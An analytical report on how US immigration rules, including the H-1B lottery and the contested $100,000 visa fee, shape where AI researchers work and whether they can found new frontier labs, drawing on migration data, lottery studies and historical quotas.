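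The 87% stay rate is close to the long-run rate for Chinese students who take a PhD in the United States, about 90% of whom have historically stayed. That is a little surprising, because between 2019 and 2025 Chinese researchers in the country faced visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. The 87% figure is based on 100 people, so the margin of error runs from about 79% to 92%, and it may be wider because co-authors of one paper can make similar career moves. Sheehan and Zhuang also classed institutions by where they are headquartered, so someone at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing would apparently count as having stayed at an American institution.

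Two of the ten who went to China founded startups (20%), compared with three of the 87 who stayed (3.4%). The first rate is about six times the second, but the sample is too small to show that returnees (people who go back after studying or working abroad) are more likely to start companies. If both groups were equally likely to found a company, at least two of the five founders would be among the ten returnees by chance about 8% of the time. The 95% ranges overlap, at roughly 3% to 56% for returnees and 1% to 10% for those who stayed.

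A real difference could also have more than one cause. Some people may return because they already plan to start a company and have found backers in China. Others may stay in American jobs because their visas make it risky to resign. Far more people stayed than left, so those who stayed still founded more startups in total. The sample is even weaker evidence about labs, since it includes just one founder of a leading Chinese lab, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which is too few to estimate a rate.

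The study shows that there was no mass departure of this group. If half of them had gone back to China, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have revealed it. The study does not cover people who started their careers after 2019, or engineers who do not publish at conferences.

### The 89% fall in the AI Index

The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers "moving to the United States" has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Lynch repeats this in a summary of the report. The report's talent section shows that the figure is net migration (arrivals minus departures), although the wording suggests a count of arrivals.

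A large fall in net migration can come from fewer arrivals or more departures. Suppose that 500 researchers arrive each month and 175 leave, a net gain of 325. The gain falls by 92%, to 26, if arrivals drop by 60%, to 201, and departures do not change. It falls by the same amount if arrivals stay at 500 and departures rise to 474.

Those net figures are close to the real ones. The AI Index gives a 12-month average for net migration of 324.6 at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. The report's percentages imply about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024, so the whole fall came after 2022. Every country's figure for 2025 is a multiple of one-twelfth, which suggests that these are monthly averages. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in the 12 months up to the peak and 312 in 2025. Both numbers are small compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors the report counts in the country.

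The figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical workers. It tracks 658,000 people in 21 countries, excluding China, who have contributed to AI research, data collections or new models. The 2025 net figures for all 21 countries add up to a gain of four people. We would expect a total near zero if Zeki counted only moves between those countries, since each arrival in one would be a departure from another. The 89% fall therefore probably leaves out researchers who arrive from China or go back there.

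Data for the last year are also likely to be incomplete. Zeki builds its career histories from public information, and people often take months to update their profiles after they move. Until they do, Zeki assumes they are still in their last known country, according to Stanford HAI's method notes. This hides recent moves in both directions, so the latest net gain tends to look too small for a country that usually gains more people than it loses. Averaging over 12 months does not correct for the missing moves.

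Zeki may have revised its numbers upwards before as people updated their profiles, although its sample also changed. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports that Zeki's 2025 edition had American arrivals and departures at the "break even" point, but the later AI Index figures imply a gain of about 130 people a month for 2024. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) described a group of 800,000 people and predicted that the United States would stop being the destination of choice for top AI talent in 2025. In that year's figures, the United States still had the largest net gain of the 21 countries, about five times that of second-placed Britain.

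The 89% figure is a poor measure of how many fewer researchers now come to the United States, but a decline is still believable. BCG, a consulting firm, reports that international moves by highly skilled workers of all kinds fell by 8.5% in the year to August 2025.

### Staying and arriving

The AI Index and the Carnegie study can both be right, because the Carnegie study followed people who were already in the country, while the AI Index measures the balance of new moves. A country can keep nearly all of its existing researchers while fewer new ones arrive. The two sources also cover largely different people, since Zeki's figures probably omit moves to and from China.

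The Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute repeated with authors from NeurIPS 2022, is better evidence on Chinese newcomers. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the share of authors who came from China rose from 29% in 2019 to nearly half in 2022. The share of all authors who worked at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%.

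In 2019, 37% of the authors from China worked at Chinese institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang give no matching figure for 2022, but the totals allow a rough estimate. If nearly everyone at a Chinese institution came from China, at least 56% of the authors from China worked at one in 2022. The same method gives 38% for 2019, close to the actual 37%.

The share of all authors in the sample who came from China and worked outside Chinese institutions still rose slightly, from about 18% in 2019 to roughly 20% in 2022. China was producing many more top researchers, and most of the increase stayed at home. The tracker stops in 2022, before the fall in the AI Index figures.

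A drop in arrivals could affect the supply of founders fairly quickly. Sutskever, Zaremba and Karpathy all helped found OpenAI within about four years of moving to the United States.

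## How do US visa rules and the $100,000 H-1B fee affect who can join or found a lab?

Foreign researchers often come to American labs on a student visa and then a work visa, and most work visas depend on an employer. That makes joining an existing lab easier than starting one. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B workers, but as of December 2026 courts have blocked it and employers are not paying it. If the fee returned, it would hurt ordinary startups much more than new labs that have raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

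### From a student visa to an H-1B

Most foreign students in the United States hold an F-1 visa. After graduating, they can usually work in their field for a year under Optional Practical Training. Since 2016, science and engineering graduates have been able to add two more years. Graduates can be self-employed during the first year, so they can start a company. In the two extra years they need an employer who will train and supervise them, which is difficult to arrange for a founder who runs the company.

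Graduates who want to stay longer usually look for an employer to sponsor them for an H-1B. The job must normally require a degree in a specific field. The visa lasts up to three years at first and six in total, and federal law allows 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities (Ramesh 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). Universities and many research organisations are exempt from this cap and can hire at any time of year.

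AI companies have to enter a lottery for H-1B visas. They register candidates in March, and from April they file full petitions for the winners, who can usually start work from October. For the 2026 fiscal year, employers made 343,981 registrations and the government selected about 120,000, or about 35%. It selects more registrations than the 85,000 visas available because some employers never file and some petitions fail. A graduate who entered three times at those odds would have a 27% chance of losing every time.

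The March 2026 H-1B lottery was the first to favour higher-paid workers. The government sorts each salary into one of four levels by comparing it with pay for the same occupation in the same area. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2025), which represents small businesses within the federal government, a candidate at the top level gets four entries and one at the bottom level gets one. The office estimated that a bottom-level candidate's chance of selection would fall by 42%.

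The change should help frontier labs, because the top wage level covers roughly the best-paid third of an occupation and most of their researchers earn far more than the minimum for that level. A young startup that pays a modest salary and offers generous shares may do worse, because shares generally don't count towards the wage, even if they later become valuable.

### O-1A visas and green cards

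Well-known researchers can often avoid the H-1B lottery by using the O-1A, a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability that has no annual cap. Applicants need a major international award or at least three of eight kinds of evidence, which include scholarly papers, original contributions, judging others' work, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay. An AI researcher who has published at leading conferences and reviewed papers for them may already meet two of these criteria, and a frontier lab's salary can meet a third.

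The O-1A is harder to get for an engineer who keeps a training run going across thousands of chips but has published nothing. Such an engineer may have the tacit knowledge that a new lab needs. Because the leading labs now publish less about their methods, more of their staff may have to rely on their pay, role and letters from colleagues to qualify.

An American employer or agent must still file the petition for an O-1A, though a company that the applicant owns can do it. Researchers can apply without an employer for the EB-1A, a category of permanent residence (a "green card"). They must meet at least three of ten criteria and persuade the government that they are among the few at the top of their field. Once they have a green card, they can resign, found a company or work unpaid for a year without asking immigration officials.

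People born in India and China often wait years for a green card. Congress generally limits each country to about 7% of the green cards available each year, based on where applicants were born, even if they have since become citizens elsewhere. In December 2025, the government was issuing green cards in the EB-1 category, which includes the EB-1A, to applicants born in India who had joined the queue before March 2022 and to those born in China who had joined before January 2023. Most other countries had no queue. In EB-2, a broader category for people with advanced degrees, the cut-off dates were May 2013 for India and June 2021 for China.

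None of the six immigrant founders listed earlier for OpenAI and Anthropic was born in India or China, so none would have faced these queues. That may be a coincidence, since the list is short and incomplete. India and China were the two most common countries of origin among the immigrant founders on the 2025 Forbes list of AI startups.

A researcher waiting for a green card must keep a temporary visa. H-1B workers can usually extend theirs beyond six years if they are far enough through the green-card process. If a worker with an employer-sponsored application changes jobs, the new employer often has to repeat much of the paperwork, though the worker normally keeps their place in the queue once the government has approved the first petition. An Indian engineer in the EB-2 queue could therefore depend on a series of sponsors for more than a decade.

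### How an H-1B worker can start a company

H-1B workers may work only for an employer that has petitioned for them. If they have already been counted against the cap, they can change jobs without entering the lottery again. They can start the new job as soon as the new employer files its petition. If they resign without a new sponsor, they have up to 60 days to find one, switch to another visa or leave the country.

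H-1B workers may set up a company and own shares in it, but they can't work there until the company has sponsored them too. The company has to offer a real job in a specialist field and promise to pay at least the standard wage for it. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, founders can own a controlling share of the company that sponsors them. These founders must spend most of their time on the specialist job, such as research, rather than on running the business. Their first two H-1B approvals last at most 18 months each.

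A founder who is an American citizen can resign, live on savings and look for investors later, but a founder on an H-1B visa needs the new company to have enough money to pay them a salary before they leave their old job. They can also keep that job while the new company sponsors them part-time, if their employment contract allows it.

A senior researcher who already has willing investors may find the visa rules more a nuisance than a barrier, especially if a co-founder who is a citizen can set up the company. Thinking Machines seems to have sponsored a co-founder successfully. Business Insider reported in 2025 that the lab's visa filings included someone described as a co-founder, with a base salary of $450,000. The filings cover H-1Bs and a few similar visas, so they don't show which one this person had.

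Researchers with less money behind them seem to wait until work restrictions end before founding companies. In *Immigrant Entrepreneurship* (2022), Rajshree Agarwal, Martin Ganco and Joseph Raffiee used National Science Foundation surveys that follow the careers of science and engineering graduates from American universities. They found that work restrictions made immigrants less likely than natives to start companies early in their careers and steered them into paid jobs closely related to their degrees. Once the restrictions ended, immigrants in these jobs became more likely than comparable natives to found incorporated companies with employees.

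The study suggests that visas delay many founders without permanently deterring them. Working in a closely related job also builds specialist knowledge, so some people may start better companies because they waited. But the comparison is not an experiment, and immigrants who obtain permanent residence may be unusually determined or able. A delay of several years could also do more harm in AI than in most fields, because investors are currently offering huge sums to researchers whose knowledge may soon be out of date.

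Visa rules also affect who joins a young company. For *Why Foreign STEM PhDs Are Unlikely to Work for US Technology Startups* (2019), Michael Roach and John Skrentny surveyed PhD students at American research universities and followed them into their first jobs. Foreign students applied to startups and received offers from them at about the same rate as Americans, but were only about half as likely to work at one. This was partly because established companies were better placed to sponsor visas and green cards.

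### Who had to pay the $100,000 fee

Trump announced the fee in a proclamation on 19 September 2025, and it took effect two days later. Employers had typically paid about $2,000 to $5,000 for an H-1B, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas*.

At first the fee seemed to cover every new petition. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* reports that the government narrowed it on 20 October to new petitions for people outside the United States. Workers renewing an H-1B and students switching to one inside the country did not have to pay. The government could also waive the fee in the national interest. Universities had no general exemption from the fee, although they are exempt from the annual H-1B cap.

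A lab could therefore hire a new PhD from Stanford without paying the fee, but might have to pay $100,000 to hire one from the University of Cambridge. Most of the immigrant founders whom Huang and colleagues traced had come to the United States to study, so a fee like this would not have applied to them. It could affect researchers who finish their training abroad, as Ilya Sutskever did in Toronto, though Canadians can often get a different visa.

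By early 2026 the government had recorded only 85 payments of the $100,000 fee, in a programme that admits 85,000 people a year under the cap. This count is poor evidence of how companies responded, because most had filed that year's petitions before the fee began and the next lottery was not until March. The employers deciding whether to pay in those months were probably mostly universities and others exempt from the cap. The count also leaves out employers who decided not to hire.

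### The fee in court

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and the Association of American Universities sued in Washington over the fee. Judge Beryl Howell upheld it on 23 December 2025. Immigration law lets presidents restrict the entry of foreigners when they find that such entry would harm the country's interests, and she held that this power was broad enough to cover the fee. HR Dive reports that she recognised H-1B workers' contribution to the economy but said it was not the court's job to settle the dispute over the fee's economic effects.

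The plaintiffs appealed six days later. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, they argued that Congress sets H-1B fees and that a president cannot impose a tax without its clear permission. A Supreme Court decision on Trump's tariffs in February 2026 gave them a new argument. The court found that the executive's power to regulate did not include a power to tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* (2026).

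The appeals court in Washington heard the case on 9 March. Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States* reports that two judges seemed uneasy with the government's claim that courts could not review the fee at all, but their unease does not show how they would rule on whether the fee was legal. Ramesh reported that the appeal was still pending on 1 October, and AIP's account of the litigation, updated on 23 November, does not mention a decision.

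A different case, brought in Boston by twenty states led by California, stopped the fee. On 8 June, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled that the fee was an unlawful tax. Fisher Phillips' *DHS Proposes New $100K H-1B Fee Through Formal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that he also faulted the government for skipping the normal rulemaking process and for failing to consider industries that rely on H-1B workers. On 12 June, he partly paused his ruling to give the government time to ask a higher court for a longer pause, according to the law firm Fredrikson (2026).

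*Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the First Circuit refused the government's request to halt the ruling on 24 July. The judges did not decide the appeal itself, but JURIST reports that they thought the government was unlikely to win it.

The proclamation was due to expire on 21 September 2026, but Trump renewed it for another year even though the government could not collect the fee. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the administration introduced further limits on hiring skilled foreigners at the same time. On 30 September, Judge Haywood Gilliam in Oakland, California, blocked the fee in a third case, brought by unions, employers and nonprofits. He found that the agencies had not followed the required procedures. The government therefore probably could not reinstate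 the fee just by winning the Boston appeal.

In December 2026 employers pay the ordinary H-1B charges and not the $100,000. The weighted lottery still applies.

### The proposed replacement

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is trying to introduce a similar fee by another route. On 24 August it proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the cap. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) gets this figure by dividing about $8.8 billion in government costs by 85,000 visas. About a third of the money would go to the agency that processes the petitions, another third to the immigration courts, and the rest to other agencies.

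Unlike the 2025 fee, the proposed fee would cover people already in the United States, which is the biggest difference for AI labs. A lab would have to pay it to move a Stanford graduate from a student visa to an H-1B. Universities and many research organisations would be exempt, as would most renewals and changes of employer. Public comments closed on 24 September. Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment law firm, says the fee could apply from 1 April 2027 if DHS adopts it and courts do not block it.

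Lawyers expect another legal fight over whether the proposed H-1B fee is really a tax. Immigration law allows fees that recover the "full costs" of processing applications, and DHS takes this to include related work by other departments. RN Law Group's *DHS Proposes a $103,265 Fee on Every H-1B Cap Petition* (2026) argues that the fee would help pay for deportation hearings and refugees' travel, which don't benefit employers. The firm represents people in immigration disputes, so it has an interest in the outcome. But an immigration lawyer quoted in Osmonbekov's *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (2026) thought this version had a better chance of surviving in court because DHS is following the usual procedure.

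The administration argues that companies use H-1B workers to replace Americans more cheaply. In the 2025 proclamation, Trump claimed that some abuses threatened national security and that the fee would still let companies hire "the best of the best". DHS argues that employers of H-1B workers can afford to pay, and that the money would otherwise come from taxpayers or from applicants with fewer resources.

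For evidence on wages, DHS uses a 2026 study by the economist George Borjas, who compared H-1B workers with Americans of similar education, age, sex, occupation and location. He estimated that employers paid the H-1B workers 16.1% less. The median H-1B worker earned $133,000 in 2025. At that gap, a comparable American would have earned about $158,500, so the employer would save roughly $153,000 over six years, which is more than the $100,000 fee.

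This calculation depends on the worker staying for six years, but another employer could hire them after one year without paying the fee. The saving is also an average across many occupations, so some employers may save nothing. A lab that pays a researcher $400,000 because few people can do the work is probably not trying to save on wages.

Critics also accuse DHS of contradicting itself, because it expects employers to pay for all 85,000 visas but also says the fee would make them less likely to choose foreign workers over Americans. Both could be true. Employers registered about four candidates for every visa in the 2026 round, so they could still fill the cap if three-quarters of those candidates dropped out. Borjas's simulations also suggest that demand would stay high enough to fill it. But if employers still used every visa, the fee would mainly change which foreign workers came rather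 than how many.

In *DHS Is Adding Another $100K Tax on H-1B Visas*, Bier (2026) wants Congress to intervene to keep the United States competitive. Bier writes for the Cato Institute, which favours more open immigration. But some technology executives liked the idea of a fee. After the 2025 proclamation, Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke favourably of using financial incentives in the visa system. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, thought a high price would reserve the visas for very valuable jobs and remove the need for a lottery. A rich lab might reasonably prefer paying $100,000 for a visa it was almost sure to get to paying $5,000 for a 35% chance.

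### Does the fee favour large labs over new ones?

The $100,000 fee is a large cost for an ordinary H-1B employer but a moderate one for a frontier lab. The table compares it with the average base salaries that Business Insider found in early 2025 visa filings by three labs. The samples are small, with 29 technical staff at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 4 at Thinking Machines. The last row shows a hypothetical startup that has raised $4 million to last two years.

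| Compared with | Yearly amount | Fee as a share of one year | Fee spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median H-1B worker's pay | $133,000 | 75% | 25% a year |
| OpenAI, average base salary | $292,115 | 34% | 11% a year |
| Anthropic, average base salary | $387,500 | 26% | 9% a year |
| Thinking Machines, average base salary | $462,500 | 22% | 7% a year |
| Small startup's whole budget | $2 million | 5% | 1.7% a year |

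Many of these researchers cost more than their base salary because they also receive valuable shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The $100,000 fee is a minor hiring expense by comparison.

Hiring three people under the proposed rule would cost the small startup $309,795, about 15% of its yearly budget, before any of them had started work. It may also have no good alternative. Britta Glennon, an economist at Wharton, told Osmonbekov that large companies can employ people in foreign offices when they can't bring them to the United States, while startups that fail to get the workers they want tend to do worse. A company with a foreign office can sometimes transfer employees to the United States on an L-1 visa, which has no lottery, after they have worked for it abroad for a year.

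DHS's estimates also show that small employers would bear a heavier burden. Of the 14,541 small organisations that filed petitions under the cap in the 2025 fiscal year, 11,051 (76%) would pay more than 1% of their annual revenue, which DHS calls a significant economic impact. It decided against a discount for small employers because larger ones might exploit it to avoid the fee.

The 76% figure does not show how many organisations the fee would "paralyze", the word in Osmonbekov's headline. A fee of $103,265 exceeds 1% of revenue for any organisation that takes in less than about $10.3 million a year, and some of these could pay it easily. For others the estimated cost is too low, because DHS counted only one fee per organisation, however many people the organisation hired.

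Revenue is an especially poor guide to what a new AI lab can afford. Any fee looks unaffordable relative to revenue if a neolab has none, but some neolabs have more than $1 billion in the bank. If Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop had paid the proposed fee for all 43 members of its founding team, it would have cost $4.4 million, or 0.4% of the $1.2 billion the lab raised.

A new lab with hundreds of millions of dollars is unlikely to fail because of the fee, and an established lab could pay it even more easily. A thousand fees of $100,000 would cost Anthropic about 1% of what Epoch AI estimates it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The fee is more likely to stop a team that has not yet raised much money, so it could reduce the number of companies founded while making little difference to the number that reach the frontier.

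New labs also recruit many of their first staff from existing ones. Neither version of the fee would normally apply when an H-1B researcher moves from Google to a new lab in the same city. Google would have paid any fee for bringing the researcher in, and the new lab would hire someone experienced without paying it. The risk of losing recruits this way might make large employers less willing to hire from abroad, which would eventually leave new labs with fewer people to hire.

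A new lab that recruits from universities would save less under the proposed rule. Foreign graduates on student visas and many researchers on university-sponsored H-1Bs have not yet been counted against the cap, so to hire them on an H-1B, the lab would have to win the lottery and then pay the $103,265. Those with the strongest publication records might qualify for an O-1A instead, which requires neither.

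## Where do people and jobs go when a country restricts skilled immigration?

When the United States refuses a visa to a skilled worker, a large company can often hire someone in another country instead. The average multinational adds about four jobs abroad for every ten refusals, with the largest increases in Canada, India and China. Startups have fewer alternatives, and those that lose the visa lottery seem to raise money less often. A refused worker who joins a foreign office of the same company doesn't add to the number of labs, but one who starts a company abroad may.

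### Multinationals hire abroad

In 2004 the annual H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 because Congress let a temporary increase expire. Employers had never reached the higher cap, but they have reached the lower one every year since. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2019) studies how this cut affected 2,263 American multinationals. It compares companies that had requested many H-1B workers in 2001, relative to their American workforce, with companies that had requested none. The two groups' foreign workforces had followed similar trends before the cut. Afterwards, the heavy users expanded their foreign workforces by 27% more than the other companies did, and were 6% more likely to start doing research in a new country.

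Heavy users of H-1B visas may differ from other companies in ways that this comparison misses, so Glennon also used the 2007 and 2008 lotteries, which awarded the visas at random. In the 2020 version of her study, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa it lost, and the most international companies hired 0.9. Her earlier draft put the average at 0.3, which she thought was probably too low because it left out offices in countries that were new to the company, as well as young companies that had planned to hire abroad from the start.

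These figures count jobs, so the person a company hires in Vancouver may not be the one who was refused a visa. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* also points out that the evidence is nearly two decades old. Remote work, however, has probably made hiring abroad easier since then.

India and China attracted jobs because they have many of the workers American companies wanted. Canada attracted them because it is close to the United States and its looser visa rules let companies bring in people from anywhere. Microsoft opened a development centre in Vancouver in 2007, and press reports at the time linked it to American visa limits.

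Some of the people who go to Canada work for Canadian employers. The United States tightened its H-1B rules in 2017, and *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy* (Brinatti and Guo, 2024) estimates that this raised Canadian visa applications by 30% in 2018. Canadian companies then increased their employment, sales and exports, according to the Bank of Canada's summary of the study.

### Companies that lose the visa lottery

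In *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2021) studied 1,866 startups that applied for H-1B workers in four years when the government allocated all the capped visas by lottery. In 58% of cases the startup wanted just one worker, so it got either that worker or no one. Over the next three years, 48.9% of startups that won every application raised more outside money, compared with 40.6% of those that lost every one.

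The researchers also found that a rise of one standard deviation in the share of applications won (at most 50 percentage points) increased patents by 5.8% and raised the chance of a stock-market listing or a sale for at least $25 million by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. The effect on funding came mainly from startups that offered their H-1B candidates high salaries relative to the standard wage for the job. This suggests that the workers brought valuable skills and were not simply cheap labour.

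*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2021) found much less benefit from winning the H-1B lottery. It studied 2,750 companies of all sizes that entered smaller lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. For companies with ten or fewer employees, an extra visa changed patenting over about eight years by between a 0.42% fall and a 0.47% rise. Each extra H-1B worker also displaced about 1.5 other workers, although the data are consistent with one-for-one replacement. These results suggest that a company that loses the lottery usually hires someone else and produces about as many inventions.

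A larger study, *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025), matched census records to about 20,000 companies that entered the 2007 H-1B visa lottery. Each win added an average of 0.83 workers to a company's staff, with little sign that it reduced the overall number of American-born graduates it employed. Companies that won all their applications were 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive than those that lost them all.

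However, each lottery win added only about 0.3 immigrant graduates, probably in part because many losing companies hired other immigrants, including some already in the country. Losing a lottery therefore hurts a company much less than losing access to foreign workers altogether, so the lottery studies may understate the effects of a broad restriction.

### Why the lottery studies disagree

The lotteries that Doran and colleagues used covered only applications that arrived on the day the government reached the cap. Dimmock and colleagues argue that a company that urgently needed a particular worker would have applied earlier, so the late applications may have been for less important hires. But Doran and colleagues found that companies that applied late had patented more than those that applied earlier, and wanted better-educated and better-paid workers.

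The odds in these lotteries also made an effect harder to detect. In the main lottery for the 2006 fiscal year, only 3.8% of applications won, which left few winners to compare with the losers. The next year, 98% won, which left few losers. In each of the lotteries that Dimmock and colleagues studied, about half or more of the applications won, which makes for a better comparison.

The studies also covered different companies. Dimmock and colleagues studied startups, mostly in technology, that had already raised an average of $40.1 million. Doran and colleagues included every kind of business that applied, so their average could hide a benefit to a few innovative companies. They checked by looking separately at companies that had patented before, and again found no increase. But their most precise results for this group came from weaker methods. For the 2008 fiscal year, for example, the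 government kept no record of who lost, so they had to infer the losers from other paperwork.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. An engineer who gets a product out on time can help a startup raise money without adding a patent. The studies do conflict on patents, but patents are a poor measure of success for an AI lab, which may keep its best methods secret. The startup results are probably the better guide to new labs, especially since Mahajan and colleagues found the strongest effects at small companies with highly skilled staff.

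### Can ordinary H-1B workers stand in for elite researchers?

The H-1B lottery turned away more than 300,000 people for fiscal year 2025, according to NFAP's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates For FY 2025* (2025). Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide could help lead a frontier lab, so even if the lottery refused several of them, they would barely affect an average across everyone refused.

Most H-1B jobs are also unlike frontier research. Doran and colleagues found that most applications were for "systems analysis and programming", with salaries closer to those of technical support staff than those of software engineers. A decade or more ago, the startups that Dimmock and colleagues studied offered candidates an average of $85,100. The average base salary in OpenAI's early 2025 visa filings was more than three times that.

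People with strong qualifications also lose the H-1B lottery. Business Today's *Did everything right and still had to leave* (2026) reports that Sunjana Ramana, a data and AI engineer with an Ivy League education, announced that she was leaving the United States after several failed attempts to get an H-1B. A senior researcher at a frontier lab would be more likely to qualify for an O-1A instead.

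If a lab did lose such a researcher, the loss would probably be greater than these studies suggest. A company can usually find another programmer, but few people have overseen the training of a frontier model. The lab would also have more reason to employ that person abroad, so Glennon's figure of 0.9 jobs per refusal may be a better guide than 0.4.

Average effects are a weak guide to the number of frontier labs because so few companies reach the frontier. In the startup sample, fewer than 1% of companies produced half of the patents. A visa rule could seriously harm that small group while hardly changing the average.

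### What happened when the United States shut out scientists in the 1920s?

The American immigration quotas of 1921 and 1924 offer better evidence on elite researchers. The 1924 law capped yearly immigration from each country at 2% of the number of people from that country counted in the 1890 census. Most immigrants from eastern and southern Europe had arrived after 1890, so the law reduced immigration from those regions the most. Immigration from Italy fell by more than 90%, while immigration from Britain and Ireland fell by 19%.

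*Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) estimates from the biographies of 82,094 American scientists that the quotas kept away 1,164 scientists from eastern and southern Europe by 1955, or about 38 a year. More than half would have come as students, even though the law exempted students and professors, so the quotas seem to have deterred many people whom the law would still have admitted. Of the scientists from these regions already in the United States, 95% stayed, similar to the 87% of Chinese AI researchers who stayed between 2019 and 2025.

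After the US immigration quotas of 1924, American scientists produced 30% fewer patents in fields where eastern and southern Europeans had been prominent, relative to other fields in the physical sciences. Canada had no such quotas and saw no similar fall, so a worldwide decline in these fields probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

The missing scientists' own patents would have made up only about 6% of the American shortfall. Moser and colleagues attribute most of the rest to scientists born in the United States, who became less productive in these fields or worked in others. These US-born scientists may have lost useful collaborators. In 1954, for example, the United States refused to let the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős return, and kept him out until 1963. Americans made up 60% of his new co-authors before the refusal but only 24% during his absence.

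The 30% figure may overstate the total loss of invention. If a scientist moved from an affected field to an unaffected one, patents would fall in the first and rise in the second, widening the gap between the two fields even if the scientist invented just as much. The quotas also reduced the supply of ordinary workers, and Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) find that the resulting labour shortage discouraged invention. That could explain part of the gap if the shortage affected some fields more than others.

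Some of the scientists whom the quotas kept out went to Palestine, where many joined the Technion, a technical university in Haifa that had existed since 1912. They helped an existing institution grow, as would a refused AI researcher who joined an established lab in London or Toronto.

### Frontier labs' offices abroad

Several American AI companies have set up research offices in Europe since 2024, mainly in places that already had many AI researchers. OpenAI announced a Zurich office in December 2024, when it hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind's team in the city. Another former DeepMind researcher, Neil Houlsby, led a research team that Anthropic built in Zurich. Microsoft announced an AI hub in London in April 2024, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI division, cited Britain's large pool of AI talent.

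These offices let the companies hire people who already lived in Europe, so they are weak evidence that American visa limits are driving research abroad. Visa limits could still have played a part, because an office in Zurich suits both researchers who prefer Switzerland and those who cannot get into the United States. Companies are unlikely to announce how many of their staff fall into each group.

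At least one researcher at a frontier lab has had to plan to leave the United States because of an immigration refusal. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the country had denied a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian at OpenAI who had worked on GPT-4.5 and lived in the United States for 12 years. A paperwork problem may have caused the denial. Chen planned to move to Vancouver and keep working for OpenAI from there, which would move the work to Canada without adding a lab.

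### When a founder settles elsewhere

Visa refusals have led some people, including an AI founder who had to move to Canada, to found companies in other countries. Kunal Bahl studied at the University of Pennsylvania and worked at Microsoft, but returned to India after failing to get an H-1B visa. He then co-founded Snapdeal, which became one of India's largest online retailers.

American visa refusals do not seem to explain the best-known new labs in Europe. Yann LeCun had worked in the United States for decades before he started AMI Labs, and David Silver was already in London when he started his lab. The three founders of Mistral, France's leading AI lab, had been working in Paris for Google DeepMind and Meta.

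When a refused researcher starts a lab abroad, the new country gains a lab, but the worldwide total rises only if the researcher would not have founded one in the United States. Someone who would have founded a lab in California may be unable to find the money or colleagues for it elsewhere, which would leave the world with one fewer.

The lottery studies cannot show which of these outcomes is most common, because they follow the companies that applied for visas, not the people those companies were unable to hire. Glennon's results show that existing companies often respond by hiring abroad, but they do not cover new companies founded by people who were refused visas.

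A foreign office can also lead to new labs, because its staff may gain experience there and leave to start their own. Meta opened an AI research lab in Paris in 2015, and two of its researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left to co-found Mistral in 2023. A visa restriction that pushes a frontier lab to do more of its research abroad could therefore add a lab in the host country years later, even if none of the researchers who were refused visas starts one.

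## Can a government gain a frontier lab by recruiting researchers?

None of the main frontier labs seems to owe its existence to a government recruitment programme. Most programmes put researchers into universities and public institutes, and they appeal more to good scientists without a team than to people who already run one. Moonshot AI in Beijing and Mistral in Paris both have founders who studied abroad or worked for foreign companies, but private money and local colleagues explain these labs better than any official offer.

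### What governments offer

China has recruited on the largest scale. In 2008 it launched the Thousand Talents Plan to attract senior scientists, mostly Chinese people working abroad. Full-time recruits typically received a bonus of 1 million yuan, plus research funding. Khang (2025), of the security-intelligence firm Strider, reports that the plan had attracted 5,208 people by 2015. Its branch for younger scientists, Young Thousand Talents, made offers to more than 3,500 people between 2011 and 2017, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). China stopped publishing totals for its talent programmes around 2017.

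China stopped promoting the plan when American investigators began looking into scientists connected with it. Its main replacement, Qiming, does not publish the names of recruits. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports typical signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help buying a home. Local governments add their own offers. Under a provincial scheme called Kunpeng, the city of Wenzhou will spend up to 200 million yuan on one recruit, including start-up funding and housing.

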